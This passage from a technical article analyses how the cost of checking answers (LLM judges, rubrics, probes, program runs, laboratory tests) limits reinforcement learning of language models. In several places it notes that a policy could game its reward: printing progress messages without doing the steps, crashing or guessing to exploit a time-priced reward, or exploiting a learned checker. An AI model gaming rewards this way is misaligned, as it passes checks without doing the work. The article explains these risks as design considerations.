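They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between producing solutions and judging them. In the main experiment, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of judgments per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore produce about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often. A judge fine-tuned for the task needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that an ordinary model with grading instructions needed to reach the same performance.

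Voting isn't available for proofs and essays, since no two are the same. The alternative to a judge is then a human reader or no reward at all, so the comparison with voting is little help in deciding whether judging them is worthwhile.

### A strong model as checker

Zhou and colleagues report a result that seems to favour checking. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o wrote 2.5 times as many tokens when it solved a problem (482 on average) as when it checked an answer from the small model Qwen3-4B (193). Accuracy was almost the same, at 95.2% when GPT-4o solved the problems and 95.4% for the small model's answers that GPT-4o accepted.

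Singhi and colleagues compared many judgments with additional solutions from the same model, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared one short check by GPT-4o with one solution by GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues treated the compute for the small model being checked, which wrote 551 tokens per answer, as minor. The checks also differed in length. GPT-4o wrote about a third as many tokens as the answer contained, while the judge in the main MATH experiment could write twice as many. The small model was right 93.8% of the time without any check, so GPT-4o had few mistakes to find.

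The 193 tokens must also exclude what GPT-4o read, since the answers alone averaged 551 tokens. Zhou and colleagues estimate, for rough comparisons, that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters at a time, compared with 4 billion for the small model. By the formula, checking an answer takes about 34 times as many operations as producing it. Together, the two models perform about 1.6 times as many operations as GPT-4o would if it solved the problem alone.

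The check therefore saves only written tokens, but it can still save money because companies that sell access to models usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written. If reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, having GPT-4o solve the problem costs about 1.5 times as much as the check.

Even this advantage may disappear on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer, which takes much of the effort of solving the problem. On hard problems, the judge's solution is often wrong. In the hard group they examined, 39% of the judgments that rejected right answers included a wrong solution by the judge. On the easiest and hardest problems, using a larger judge made little difference, as GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than a judge with 7 billion parameters, and both gains were small.

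### Scoring against written criteria

Long answers to open questions rarely have one right version, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. For a question about why the sky is blue, three criteria might be that the answer names the scattering of light, explains why blue light scatters more than red, and doesn't claim that the sky reflects the sea. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

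*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes systems that call the judge separately for each rubric criterion from those that assess all criteria in a single call. Questions in one science dataset have 7.5 criteria on average, so a training step with 512 answers would require about 3,840 judge calls if each criterion were assessed separately, and 512 if all were assessed together.

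Each separate call also reads the whole answer again. Suppose the question and answer take 1,000 tokens and the rubric has eight criteria of 50 tokens each. Eight separate calls read 8,400 tokens, while one combined call reads 1,400. The separate calls let a developer see exactly which criteria an answer met and control how much each one counts. A combined call can account for how the criteria interact, but its overall score is harder to explain.

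*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses combined calls to train agents that search the web and write research reports. It divides each attempt into planning, research, review and writing, so that early decisions can earn their own rewards. For each question, one call compares the attempts and writes criteria for all four stages, and then one call per attempt scores every stage. With 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, that would be 544 calls.

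Li and colleagues estimate that judging cost them 60% to 70% less than it did in DR Tulu, an earlier system that scored only the final report but made a separate call for each criterion. Assessing more of the agent's work can therefore cost less if the judge makes fewer calls. But the two systems differ in other ways, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the saving came from combining calls.

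### A judge that writes nothing

A judge model can also use less compute by not writing out a verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state. The language model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads a question, an answer and one criterion. The probe then converts the numbers the model has computed at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. Only the probe needs training.

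The model's internal state was much more informative than its written verdicts. In a test on science questions, a probe of that state scored 0.835 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to criteria that are met and criteria that aren't. Written verdicts from the same model scored 0.443, and those from a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.609.

Xie and colleagues then trained the same policy with GRPO, taking rewards from either the probe or the 8-billion-parameter judge. Both assessed one criterion at a time.

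| | Probe on a 1.7B model | 8B generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 8,390 s | 89,912 s |
| Length of the training run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's final score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The generative judge took 10.7 times as long. Its larger size accounts for a factor of about 4.7 in operations, and much of the rest probably comes from writing the verdicts. The whole training run took only 1.26 times as long, because many judge calls ran in parallel, fitting 25 hours of judging into an 11-hour run, and because the policy had to write its answers and update its weights in either case.

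GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and also graded the finished policies, which weakens the final scores as evidence for the probe. The probe was trained to predict GPT-4o's judgments, while the 8-billion-parameter judge was not, so some of the probe's 0.049 lead may come from that training.

People preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the original policy's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons. Probe training also raised the policy's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%. These results suggest that the training did more than increase agreement with GPT-4o. But neither test included the policy trained with the generative judge, so the results don't show which reward was better.

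Probes on other model sizes gave very different results. Policies trained with probes on models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.562, 0.588 and 0.506. The two larger probes had been slightly more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one in the earlier test, but their policies did worse. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the maximum score, so scores within a group differed too little for GRPO to learn much from them. Policies may also learn to exploit a learned checker, so its accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't fully predict how well it works as a reward. Because results varied so much between probes, a lead of 0.049 for one of them doesn't establish that probes provide better rewards than generative judges.

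The saving in judging time is more convincing. The probe used in training needed GPT-4o labels for only 500 answers, a fixed cost of about $2.43. It also worked fairly well outside its original subject. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine.

### Many judges in one small model

A small checker can also learn from a large group of checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and generative judges, most with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Averaging their scores would give unreliable checkers as much influence as good ones, so Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy.

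It does this with very few labelled answers, by looking at how often the checkers agree. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and let each checker have a true positive rate a and a false positive rate b. If two checkers make their errors independently, then

share of answers that both accept = p × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − p) × b₁ × b₂

Weaver can count the left side without knowing which answers are right, and it estimates p from labels for about 1% of the questions. With 33 checkers, there are 528 pairs but only 66 unknown rates, so it can search for the rates that best fit the counts. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is right. The independence assumption is an approximation, because real checkers often make the same mistakes on hard questions.

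Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, and Weaver chose one. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 68.4% for taking the first answer. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of the questions, which is the highest score any selection method could get.

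On GPQA Diamond, the best single judge chose the right answer 61.1% of the time. Asking it five times with different prompts lowered accuracy to 57.2%, while using five different judges raised it to 65.2%. Repeated judgments by one model share many of the same mistakes, so the earlier estimate of 19 judgments for a strong policy's errors is probably too low.

Running 33 large checkers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It processes the question and answer in one pass and generates no text. On GPQA Diamond, it chose the right answer 71.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the full system. It reduced the compute for checking by 99.97%, but the total for producing and checking answers by only 97.3%, because nearly all the remaining compute went to producing the answers. With the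 small model, the ratio of checking compute to producing compute was 0.0057. That ratio and the 97.3% reduction imply a ratio of around 35 for the full system.

The small model's accuracy depends on its training data, which the full system has to produce. The 71.8% accuracy came from training on 80% of the questions in the set and testing on the rest. When the model trained on only 5% of the questions, accuracy fell to 42.6%, about the same as taking the first answer without any checking. It did almost as badly on the other three sets with so little data.

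Training the small model on 80% of GPQA Diamond requires running the full system on about 158 questions, which takes about 5,500 times as much compute as writing 100 answers to one question. When this compute is spread over later use, grading takes less compute on average than answering only after about 5,600 more questions. A large training run could easily reach that number, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the small model only to select finished answers and didn't train a policy on its scores.

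## What happens when one check takes hours or needs a laboratory?

Developers can use a smaller model to grade answers, but some answers can't be judged just by reading them. Suppose the task is to write a program that trains a machine-learning model to recognise plant diseases in photographs. A language model can write the program in a minute or two. To score the program, the developer has to run it, which can take hours, and then test the trained model on photographs that weren't used in training.

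In the earlier invented example, a rollout takes two GPU-seconds. If each program then trains for an hour on one GPU, checking a rollout costs 1,800 times as much as producing it. At the same rental price, the 512 rollouts in one of DeepSeek-R1's training steps would cost about $1 to produce and $1,843 to check.

Shrinking the data can shorten a check. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, created artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each. Programs ran more than 13 times faster, which made it practical to train a policy on its own attempts. However, the best program for 100 examples may not be the best for 100,000, because some methods do well only with a lot of data.

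### Why fast programs win

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) kept the real datasets. They trained a three-billion-parameter policy separately on each of 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions. Each run took one to three days on eight GPUs.

If the trainer waited for the slowest program in every batch, much of the hardware would be idle. Many training systems therefore work asynchronously, running programs in parallel and updating the policy with whatever results have come in. On a text-classification task, this led the policy to write faster and faster programs. It settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

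Yang and colleagues explain this by counting how many runs finish in a given period:

finished runs of a program = probability that the policy writes it × length of the period ÷ run time

Each finished run contributes to an update, so a program that takes 30 times as long contributes a thirtieth as often. Many small pushes towards the fast program can outweigh a few larger ones towards the slow program, even if the slow program scores better. Slow programs also hit the time limit more often.

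Their correction multiplies each run's contribution by its run time. The slow program still finishes a thirtieth as often, but each of its runs counts 30 times as much, so run time cancels out and the program's total contribution depends only on its probability and its advantage. In practice, they divide the run time by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

The table applies the formula to two invented programs that the policy is equally likely to write.

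| | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Finished runs in an hour | 30 | 1 |
| Finished runs × run time | 30 | 30 |
| Score per minute | 0.64 | 0.023 |

The formula holds only if each kind of program gets a fixed share of the computing time. In many systems, a processor starts a new program as soon as it finishes the last one. Over a long period it completes both kinds equally often, spending most of its time on the slow kind. Fast programs still have an advantage, because their results arrive first and change the policy before any slow programs finish. But multiplying by the full run time would overcorrect for this advantage.

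With the correction, the policy tried gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It takes longer than logistic regression but scored higher. Average run times still tended to fall during training, so either some of the bias remained or the policy was finding quicker ways to reach the same score.

Yang and colleagues also gave failed runs partial credit so that the policy could learn more from them. A separate copy of the original model adds print statements to each program to report steps such as loading the data and training the model. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each completed step adds 0.1. If the policy wrote the print statements itself, it could learn to print the messages without doing the steps.

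### A price for each second

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, argue that the policy should learn to reduce run time. Yang also co-wrote the 2025 paper, but the two methods have different goals. The 2025 method is designed to maximise the score, and it removes the influence of run time on the updates. The 2026 method is designed to maximise the score per unit of time, so it deliberately favours fast programs. In the table, the slow program has the higher score, but the fast one scores 27 times as much per unit of time.

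The newer method charges each program for its time:

adjusted reward = score − price per second × run time

The penalty per second is an estimate, based on past attempts, of the score per second that the policy could get by always choosing what currently looks best. Suppose the best program so far scores 0.7 in 10 seconds, so the penalty is 0.07 per second. That program's adjusted reward is 0.7 − 0.7, or 0. A program that scores 0.8 in 30 seconds gets 0.8 − 2.1, or −1.3. The penalty per second rises as the policy finds more efficient programs.

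A program that crashes on its first line scores 0 and takes almost no time, so its adjusted reward is about 0, as good as the best working program's. Tian and Yang close this loophole by giving every failed program a score of −10 and treating it as if it had used the full time limit.

A similar problem can arise with programs that work. Some tasks use AUC as the score, so a program that guesses in a tenth of a second scores 0.5, or five points per second, far more than most serious attempts earn. Rewarding only the improvement over guessing would remove the incentive to guess.

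Tian and Yang trained a four-billion-parameter policy on 22 MLE-bench tasks, with a limit of 10 or 20 minutes per program. Within the same time budget, it performed 19.2% better on average than a policy trained on scores alone, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In one example, the policy trained on scores alone wrote a gradient-boosting program that ran for 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The other policy used logistic regression, the worse choice in the 2025 example, and its program ran for 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

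In another experiment, the policy suggests changes to a program that trains a small language model on eight GPUs. The goal is to reduce the model's error to 3.28 as quickly as possible. The paper's method got below that target by a margin 85.7% larger than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The percentage compares the margins, which are much smaller than the error itself.

The better goal depends on what the developer needs. Someone who will use the finished program for years can accept a slow training run. If the policy has to try many ideas before a deadline, a small gain in score may not justify a run that takes up most of the time.

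### Predicting the winner

Both methods still run every program, as do search agents such as AIDE and ML-Master. In these agents, a language model writes a program, and the agent runs it and uses its score to decide which program to improve next. They discard most of the programs they run. A newer agent, ForeAgent, first has a language model predict which of two programs would do better, and runs only the overall winner of a series of such comparisons. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,438 pairs of programs with known results to test such predictions. A general model picked the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

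In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model, ForeCritic, specifically to make this choice. They call this kind of learned checker a World Reward Model because it learns from the results of real runs. ForeCritic reads the task, both programs and a report on the data, then gives the probability that each program would win, without writing any text. They trained it on 5,000 of the pairs and tested it on 12,438 others.

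| Method | Better program picked |
|---|---|
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |
| The same model before this training | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with written reasoning | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| Running both programs and comparing validation scores | 72.2% |

The test sets overlap but aren't identical. The last row shows that running the programs doesn't always reveal which one is better either. A validation score comes from data the agent sets aside for testing, and the program that scores higher on that data may do worse on the competition's own test data.

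All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in training, as did many of the programs. ForeCritic could therefore have learned which programs usually win and picked them without comparing them closely with the other program in the pair. Both programs were new in only 501 of the test pairs, and accuracy on these was 71.5%. These pairs seem to be harder, since the model did worse on them before training too, at 48.1%. Training raised accuracy by 23 points on these pairs and 25 overall, so most of the benefit applied to new programs too.

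The evidence for new tasks is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested ForeCritic on 91 pairs of programs from ten tasks, nine of which were absent from its training data. It was right in 70.3% of its judgments, compared with 63.7% for a general model, a difference that could be due to chance. Reversing the order of the two programs in each pair changed its choice for 22 of the 91 pairs.

ForeCritic's probabilities are well calibrated: choices it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. It gave a probability of at least 90% for 38% of the test pairs, and was right on 95.2% of those. An agent can therefore accept the high-probability predictions and run the programs for the rest. The untrained model's probabilities would be useless for this, because they averaged 89% while its choices were right only 54.5% of the time.

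### No new evidence without a run

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of any checker that doesn't run the programs. Even after reading the task, the data report and both programs, a checker can't be certain which will win, because it hasn't seen all the data and training involves chance. Suppose that, given everything the checker can read, the first program has a 70% chance of winning. If the checker picks that program with probability q, its chance of being right is

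0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

This is at most 0.7, when the checker always picks the first program. Writing out a detailed prediction of the training run first would add no evidence about the real run, because the checker would base the prediction on the same text. More reasoning or a larger model can't raise the limit either. An actual training run can, even if it uses only one of the programs and a small sample of the data.

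The limit also applies to ForeCritic, and the theorem doesn't show how close any model comes to it. Written reasoning and training on past results may both help a model make better use of what it has read. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ForeCritic beat the general models. It more likely did so because it had learned from thousands of real results for the same tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare different training signals on models of the same size, so it's unclear how much ForeCritic gains from choosing directly instead of predicting the run first.

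They do offer one argument against predicting whole runs. A training log contains a few words about the final score and many about progress, so a model that learns to reproduce logs may concentrate on the progress reports. In their example, one program succeeds 80% of the time and the other 30%. Each log also has ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse one. A model that has to use one rate for every entry in a log estimates 16% for the better program and 85% for the worse one, so it always picks the wrong program. Real language models don't have this restriction, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

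### Faster searches

Lee and colleagues then used ForeCritic in three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced every program run except runs of the final program and any repaired versions of it. In ForeAgent, it replaced the language model that compared programs. They tried each version once on each of ten tasks.

| Agent | Original time | Time with ForeCritic | Speed-up | Original score | Score with ForeCritic |
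|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 s | 725 s | 4.4× | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 s | 497 s | 7.5× | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 s | 884 s | 4.7× | 0.527 | 0.607 |

The speed-ups are large, but the scores are hard to interpret. They average ten measures, and on three a lower number is better, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better programs. With one run per task, chance could also account for some of the differences. When Lee and colleagues used a checker that was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents had lower average scores, which suggests that the checker's accuracy matters.

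ForeCritic took about 1.3 seconds per comparison. Training it took 33 GPU-hours, or $120 at the invented rental price, excluding the runs that produced its training data. Lee and colleagues reused results that Zheng and colleagues had already collected, but a developer with a new kind of task would first have to run many programs to produce training data.

ForeCritic guided a search and did not supply rewards for training the language model that wrote the programs. That model stayed the same throughout, so it couldn't learn to write programs that ForeCritic overrates.

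### Protein designs in the laboratory

Developers can rent more computers to run more programs at once, but if the answer is a design for a physical object, someone has to make the object before anyone can test it. Protein binders, which are proteins that stick to a particular target, are a well-documented example. Many drugs and diagnostic tests depend on them.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models designed binders for 16 targets. The models could spend 24 hours and $10,000 of computing on one target, or 48 hours and $50,000 on 14 targets at once. They delivered a ranked list of 30 designs for each target, so the budget per design was $333 for a single target and $119 for the group of 14.

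The models ranked their designs mainly by a computed score. To calculate it, several structure-prediction programs each predict how the design and its target would fit together and assign a confidence level to that prediction.

Two companies then made and tested the designs independently. One of them, Adaptyv, turns each design into DNA and uses it to make the protein without living cells. It attaches the protein to a sensor and passes the target over it at five concentrations, for five minutes each. The sensor detects whether the target sticks and how strongly.

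One target clumped together and gave no usable results. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their target. The models' ranking was useful, but even among the designs they ranked first, only 49% bound.

Shanehsazzadeh also measured the score's average precision, which is 1 if every binder ranks above every non-binder and roughly equals the share of binders if the order is random. It was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. This probably understates how useful the score is, because the models had already used it to discard weak designs. Among the designs that bound, the score was little help in predicting how strongly they bound.

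The score was also little help in identifying targets for which almost every design would fail. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, although a known binder did, so the target was working. The three least successful targets, including MBP, had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, was only slightly higher at 0.72, yet 54 of its 90 designs bound.

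Better scores would help. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested binders, found that scores focused on the surface where the two proteins meet outperform other common scores. But results from different studies are hard to compare because research groups don't evaluate designs in a standard way, as Liu, Ren and colleagues explain in *ProtDBench* (2026).

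Laboratory tests can be wrong too. Both companies measured 1,235 of the designs, and their results agreed for 89%. Because most designs don't bind, the results would still agree about 62% of the time if each laboratory assigned them at random in the same proportions. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method, since the second company attached each design to part of an antibody and made it in human cells. Shanehsazzadeh combined both sets of results to decide which designs counted as binders.

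### Two weeks for a reward

Adaptyv says that a laboratory can test a set of designs in "a couple of weeks", and that a small project costs a couple of thousand dollars in total, including AI, computing and laboratory work. This is a rough estimate from a company that sells the tests, but it suggests that the laboratory work could cost less than the $10,000 available for designing binders to one target. The ratio of checking cost to design cost may therefore be below 1. Checking still takes about 14 times as long as designing, because the models produced their designs in a day.

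This delay makes laboratory results impractical as a reward for every rollout. If each training step had to wait two weeks, the 50 steps used in the Dockerless experiment would take almost two years. A developer could keep training the policy on other tasks in the meantime, but the results would then apply to designs from an outdated version of the policy. Targets like MBP would also be a problem, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every design fails. Even the 1,320 designs in this study, each counted as one rollout, would be enough for fewer than three training steps at 512 verdicts per step.

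The number of tests is less of an obstacle when a laboratory can automate them. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and reduced the cost of making a protein by about 40%. That many results would be enough for 70 training steps of 512 rollouts each. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the model using the results to decide which experiments to try next. Each result can inform many new proposals, so the model doesn't need a laboratory test for every idea it considers.

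## How does the cost of checking limit the rewards that training can use?

Most checks are much faster than a laboratory test, so the main limit on their use is money, which could pay for more rollouts instead.

### What a budget buys

If producing a rollout costs p and the ratio of checking cost to production cost is r, each checked rollout costs p × (1 + r), and checking accounts for r ÷ (1 + r) of that total. Suppose a budget would pay for 51,200 unchecked rollouts, enough for 100 training steps of 512 rollouts each. The last two columns show how many more checked rollouts the same budget buys if the price of either production or checking halves.

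| Cost ratio | Share spent on checks | Checked rollouts | Training steps | Gain if rollouts cost half | Gain if checks cost half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7% | 47,407 | 93 | 86% | 4% |
| 1 | 50% | 25,600 | 50 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 507 | 1 | 0.5% | 98% |

At a ratio of 0.08, close to what Dockerless needed in elapsed time, checking hardly affects how much training the budget allows. At 100, the whole budget covers about one training step, and a smaller policy or a faster GPU makes almost no difference. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, likewise concludes that when checking costs far more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many checks a budget allows. It offers no general formula for dividing a budget between the two, because the best split depends on how much accuracy a more costly check adds, which differs between fields.

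The table leaves out the cost of updating the policy's weights. If updating costs as much per rollout as generation does, checks at a ratio of 1 make up a third of the total cost instead of half.

### How many checks a task needs

GRPO scores every attempt in a group, so larger groups require more checks per task. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments to look for the best group size at each budget. The best size rose with the total number of rollouts and then levelled off, at about 512 attempts for problems that the starting policy solved 30% to 60% of the time. The best size was smaller for problems that the starting policy solved at most 6% of the time, because very large groups used too many attempts on problems the policy never solved. Training with small groups raised accuracy fastest at first, but accuracy stopped rising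 at a lower level.

Cheng and colleagues counted only rollouts, not checks. When checks are expensive, the same money buys fewer rollouts, so the best group size shrinks and the policy may never get past the level where it stops improving with small groups.

Hard tasks also need more checks because many groups contain no success. If a policy solves a task 2% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 contain a right answer, so the developer runs an average of 58 checks for each group that the policy can learn from. At a success rate of 50%, nearly every group is useful, and the average falls to 16 checks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples extra tasks to replace them. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a set-up in which DAPO samples three times as many tasks per step as GRPO. This gives fuller training batches but triples the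 number of checks, because DAPO has to check a group's answers before it can discard the group.

### Waiting for the slowest check

As with Lean proofs, a few slow checks can hold up a whole training step. Suppose a group of GPUs writes 512 rollouts in 100 seconds. Most checks take 10 seconds, but one in a hundred takes 100 seconds. A step has a 99.4% chance of including at least one slow check, so the GPUs wait 100 seconds in almost every step and are idle half the time. Without the slow checks, they would be idle only 9% of the time.

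Larger batches reduce this waste. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run that generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches of 512, each used for one update. In the invented example, the GPUs would then generate answers for 1,600 seconds and wait for 100, or only 6% of the time. However, the later updates would learn from answers generated by a slightly outdated policy.

### How much should a task cost?

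The fixed cost of a task also limits how many tasks training can use, since a developer who pays $1,000 for each task can afford far fewer than one who generates them automatically for $2. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a choice between quality and quantity, because cheap tasks tend to give less informative rewards and to resemble other tasks.

They argue that the price of a task should depend on how much computation it will use. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, and by August 2025 attempts at the most demanding training tasks took around 100,000. They used a growth rate of about five times a year to make the forecast behind the $2,400 of computation per task mentioned earlier. They regard tasks and computation as complements, so spending too little on one wastes money spent on the other. They therefore considered it already inefficient to spend much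 less than $500 on a task, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars.

Two things can be complements without deserving equal spending. Suppose that what a policy learns from a task grows as F to the power a, where F is the price of the task, and that each task uses computation worth C. A budget B buys B ÷ (F + C) tasks, so the total learned is

B × F^a ÷ (F + C)

This is highest when F = C × a ÷ (1 − a). If C is $2,400, the best price is $2,400 when a is 0.5 and $267 when a is 0.1. Spending on tasks should therefore rise in proportion to computation, as Erdil and colleagues say, but the amount depends on how much more a policy learns from an expensive task, and they give no measurement of that. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers accept a high figure. The range of $200 to $2,000 that people in the industry reported to Barber and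 Denain includes the $500 but not the few thousand.

### When is a noisy checker the better buy?

A developer can also use a cheaper checker that makes mistakes. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, right answers earn an average reward equal to the checker's true positive rate, and wrong answers earn an average equal to its false positive rate. The gap between them, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and it equals 1 for a perfect checker. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so only this gap affects which answers become more likely.

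A smaller gap is harder to detect among the random differences between rollouts. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many. If the gap is multiplied by J, the error must be multiplied by J too, which takes about 1/J² times as many rollouts. With a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.20, J is 0.75 and the developer needs about 1.8 times as many.

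The noisy checker is then the better buy if

(1 + c) ÷ J² < 1 + r

where c is its own cost ratio and r is that of the reference check. If the noisy checker is free and J is 0.75, it wins only when the reference check costs more than about 0.8 of a rollout.

Real reward models often have a lower J. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on right answers and on deliberately spoiled ones, made for example by changing a number or adding a bug. The last two columns apply the rule above.

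| Checker | True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Rollouts needed | Wins, if free, above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 61% | 2% | 0.59 | 2.9× | 1.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 68% | 22% | 0.46 | 4.7× | 3.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programs | 77% | 53% | 0.24 | 18× | 17 |

Comparing an answer with a key or running a short program takes far less compute than a rollout, so these models would not be worth using where such a check exists. The rates may also differ for mistakes the policy makes on its own.

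The factor of 1/J² comes from a proof about Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) showed that when rewards are corrected for known error rates, noise multiplies the number of samples Q-learning needs by at most about 1/J². The proof doesn't cover GRPO, so the factor is only a rule of thumb there.

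It is also too optimistic for hard tasks. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors multiply GRPO's average update by J × σ ÷ σ′, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ′ that of the noisy ones. If every rollout adds about the same random error to the update, the number of rollouts needed grows as the inverse square of this factor. For the checker with rates of 0.95 and 0.20, that gives:

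| Policy's success rate | Rollouts needed | Free checker wins above a ratio of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7× | 0.7 |
| 10% | 3.9× | 2.9 |
| 2% | 15× | 14 |

At a success rate of 2%, only 9% of the answers this checker accepts are right. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the checker has an 83% chance of accepting at least one, and the update then makes that answer more likely. A perfect checker would reject all eight and leave the policy unchanged. A checker with the same J that accepts 75% of right answers and no wrong ones would need only 1.3 times as many rollouts as a perfect checker. For hard tasks, a low false positive rate therefore matters much more than a high true positive rate.

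These estimates assume that the checker's errors are random, so no kind of wrong answer is more likely to pass than another. They also assume that the error rates stay the same as the policy changes, that the reference check is perfect, and that the only costs of extra rollouts are generating and checking them. If updating the weights on a rollout costs as much as generating it, the break-even ratio for J = 0.75 rises from about 0.8 to 1.6.

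### Does noise change where training ends?

The calculation supposes that extra rollouts can make up for a noisy checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat each task as a choice between a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case, with one of each, let w be the probability that the policy chooses the wrong approach and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On average, GRPO changes w at the rate

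−η × (J ÷ σ′) × w² × (1 − w)²

In this theory, w keeps falling towards zero as long as J is above zero, so noise that leaves J positive affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. If J is zero, w has no consistent trend, and if J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. A policy that never finds the right approach learns nothing even with a perfect checker, because (1 − w) is zero.

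Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker, a factor of 1/J rather than 1/J². Their factor is smaller because their formula describes the average movement and ignores the random error of finite groups. If groups are large enough to make that error negligible, a checker with a J of 0.75 needs only 1.33 times as many rollouts. If that checker is free, using it is cheaper overall once the reference check costs more than a third as much as a rollout.

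They tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter policy on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the test verdicts. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
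| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The false negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. The results clearly support the predicted change of direction at J = 0. They are much weaker evidence about where training ends, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps. The policy had gained 5.8 points with a J of 0.7, compared with 8.0 points with perfect verdicts. It could have been still climbing to the same accuracy or close to levelling off at a lower one, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about which.

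The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, with the policy gaining 3.2 points under one but only 1.8 under the other, whose errors were false positives. The formula accounts for the difference. At a success rate of 12.8%, false positives make the noisy rewards vary much more, so learning should start less than half as fast.

### Does more computation close the gap?

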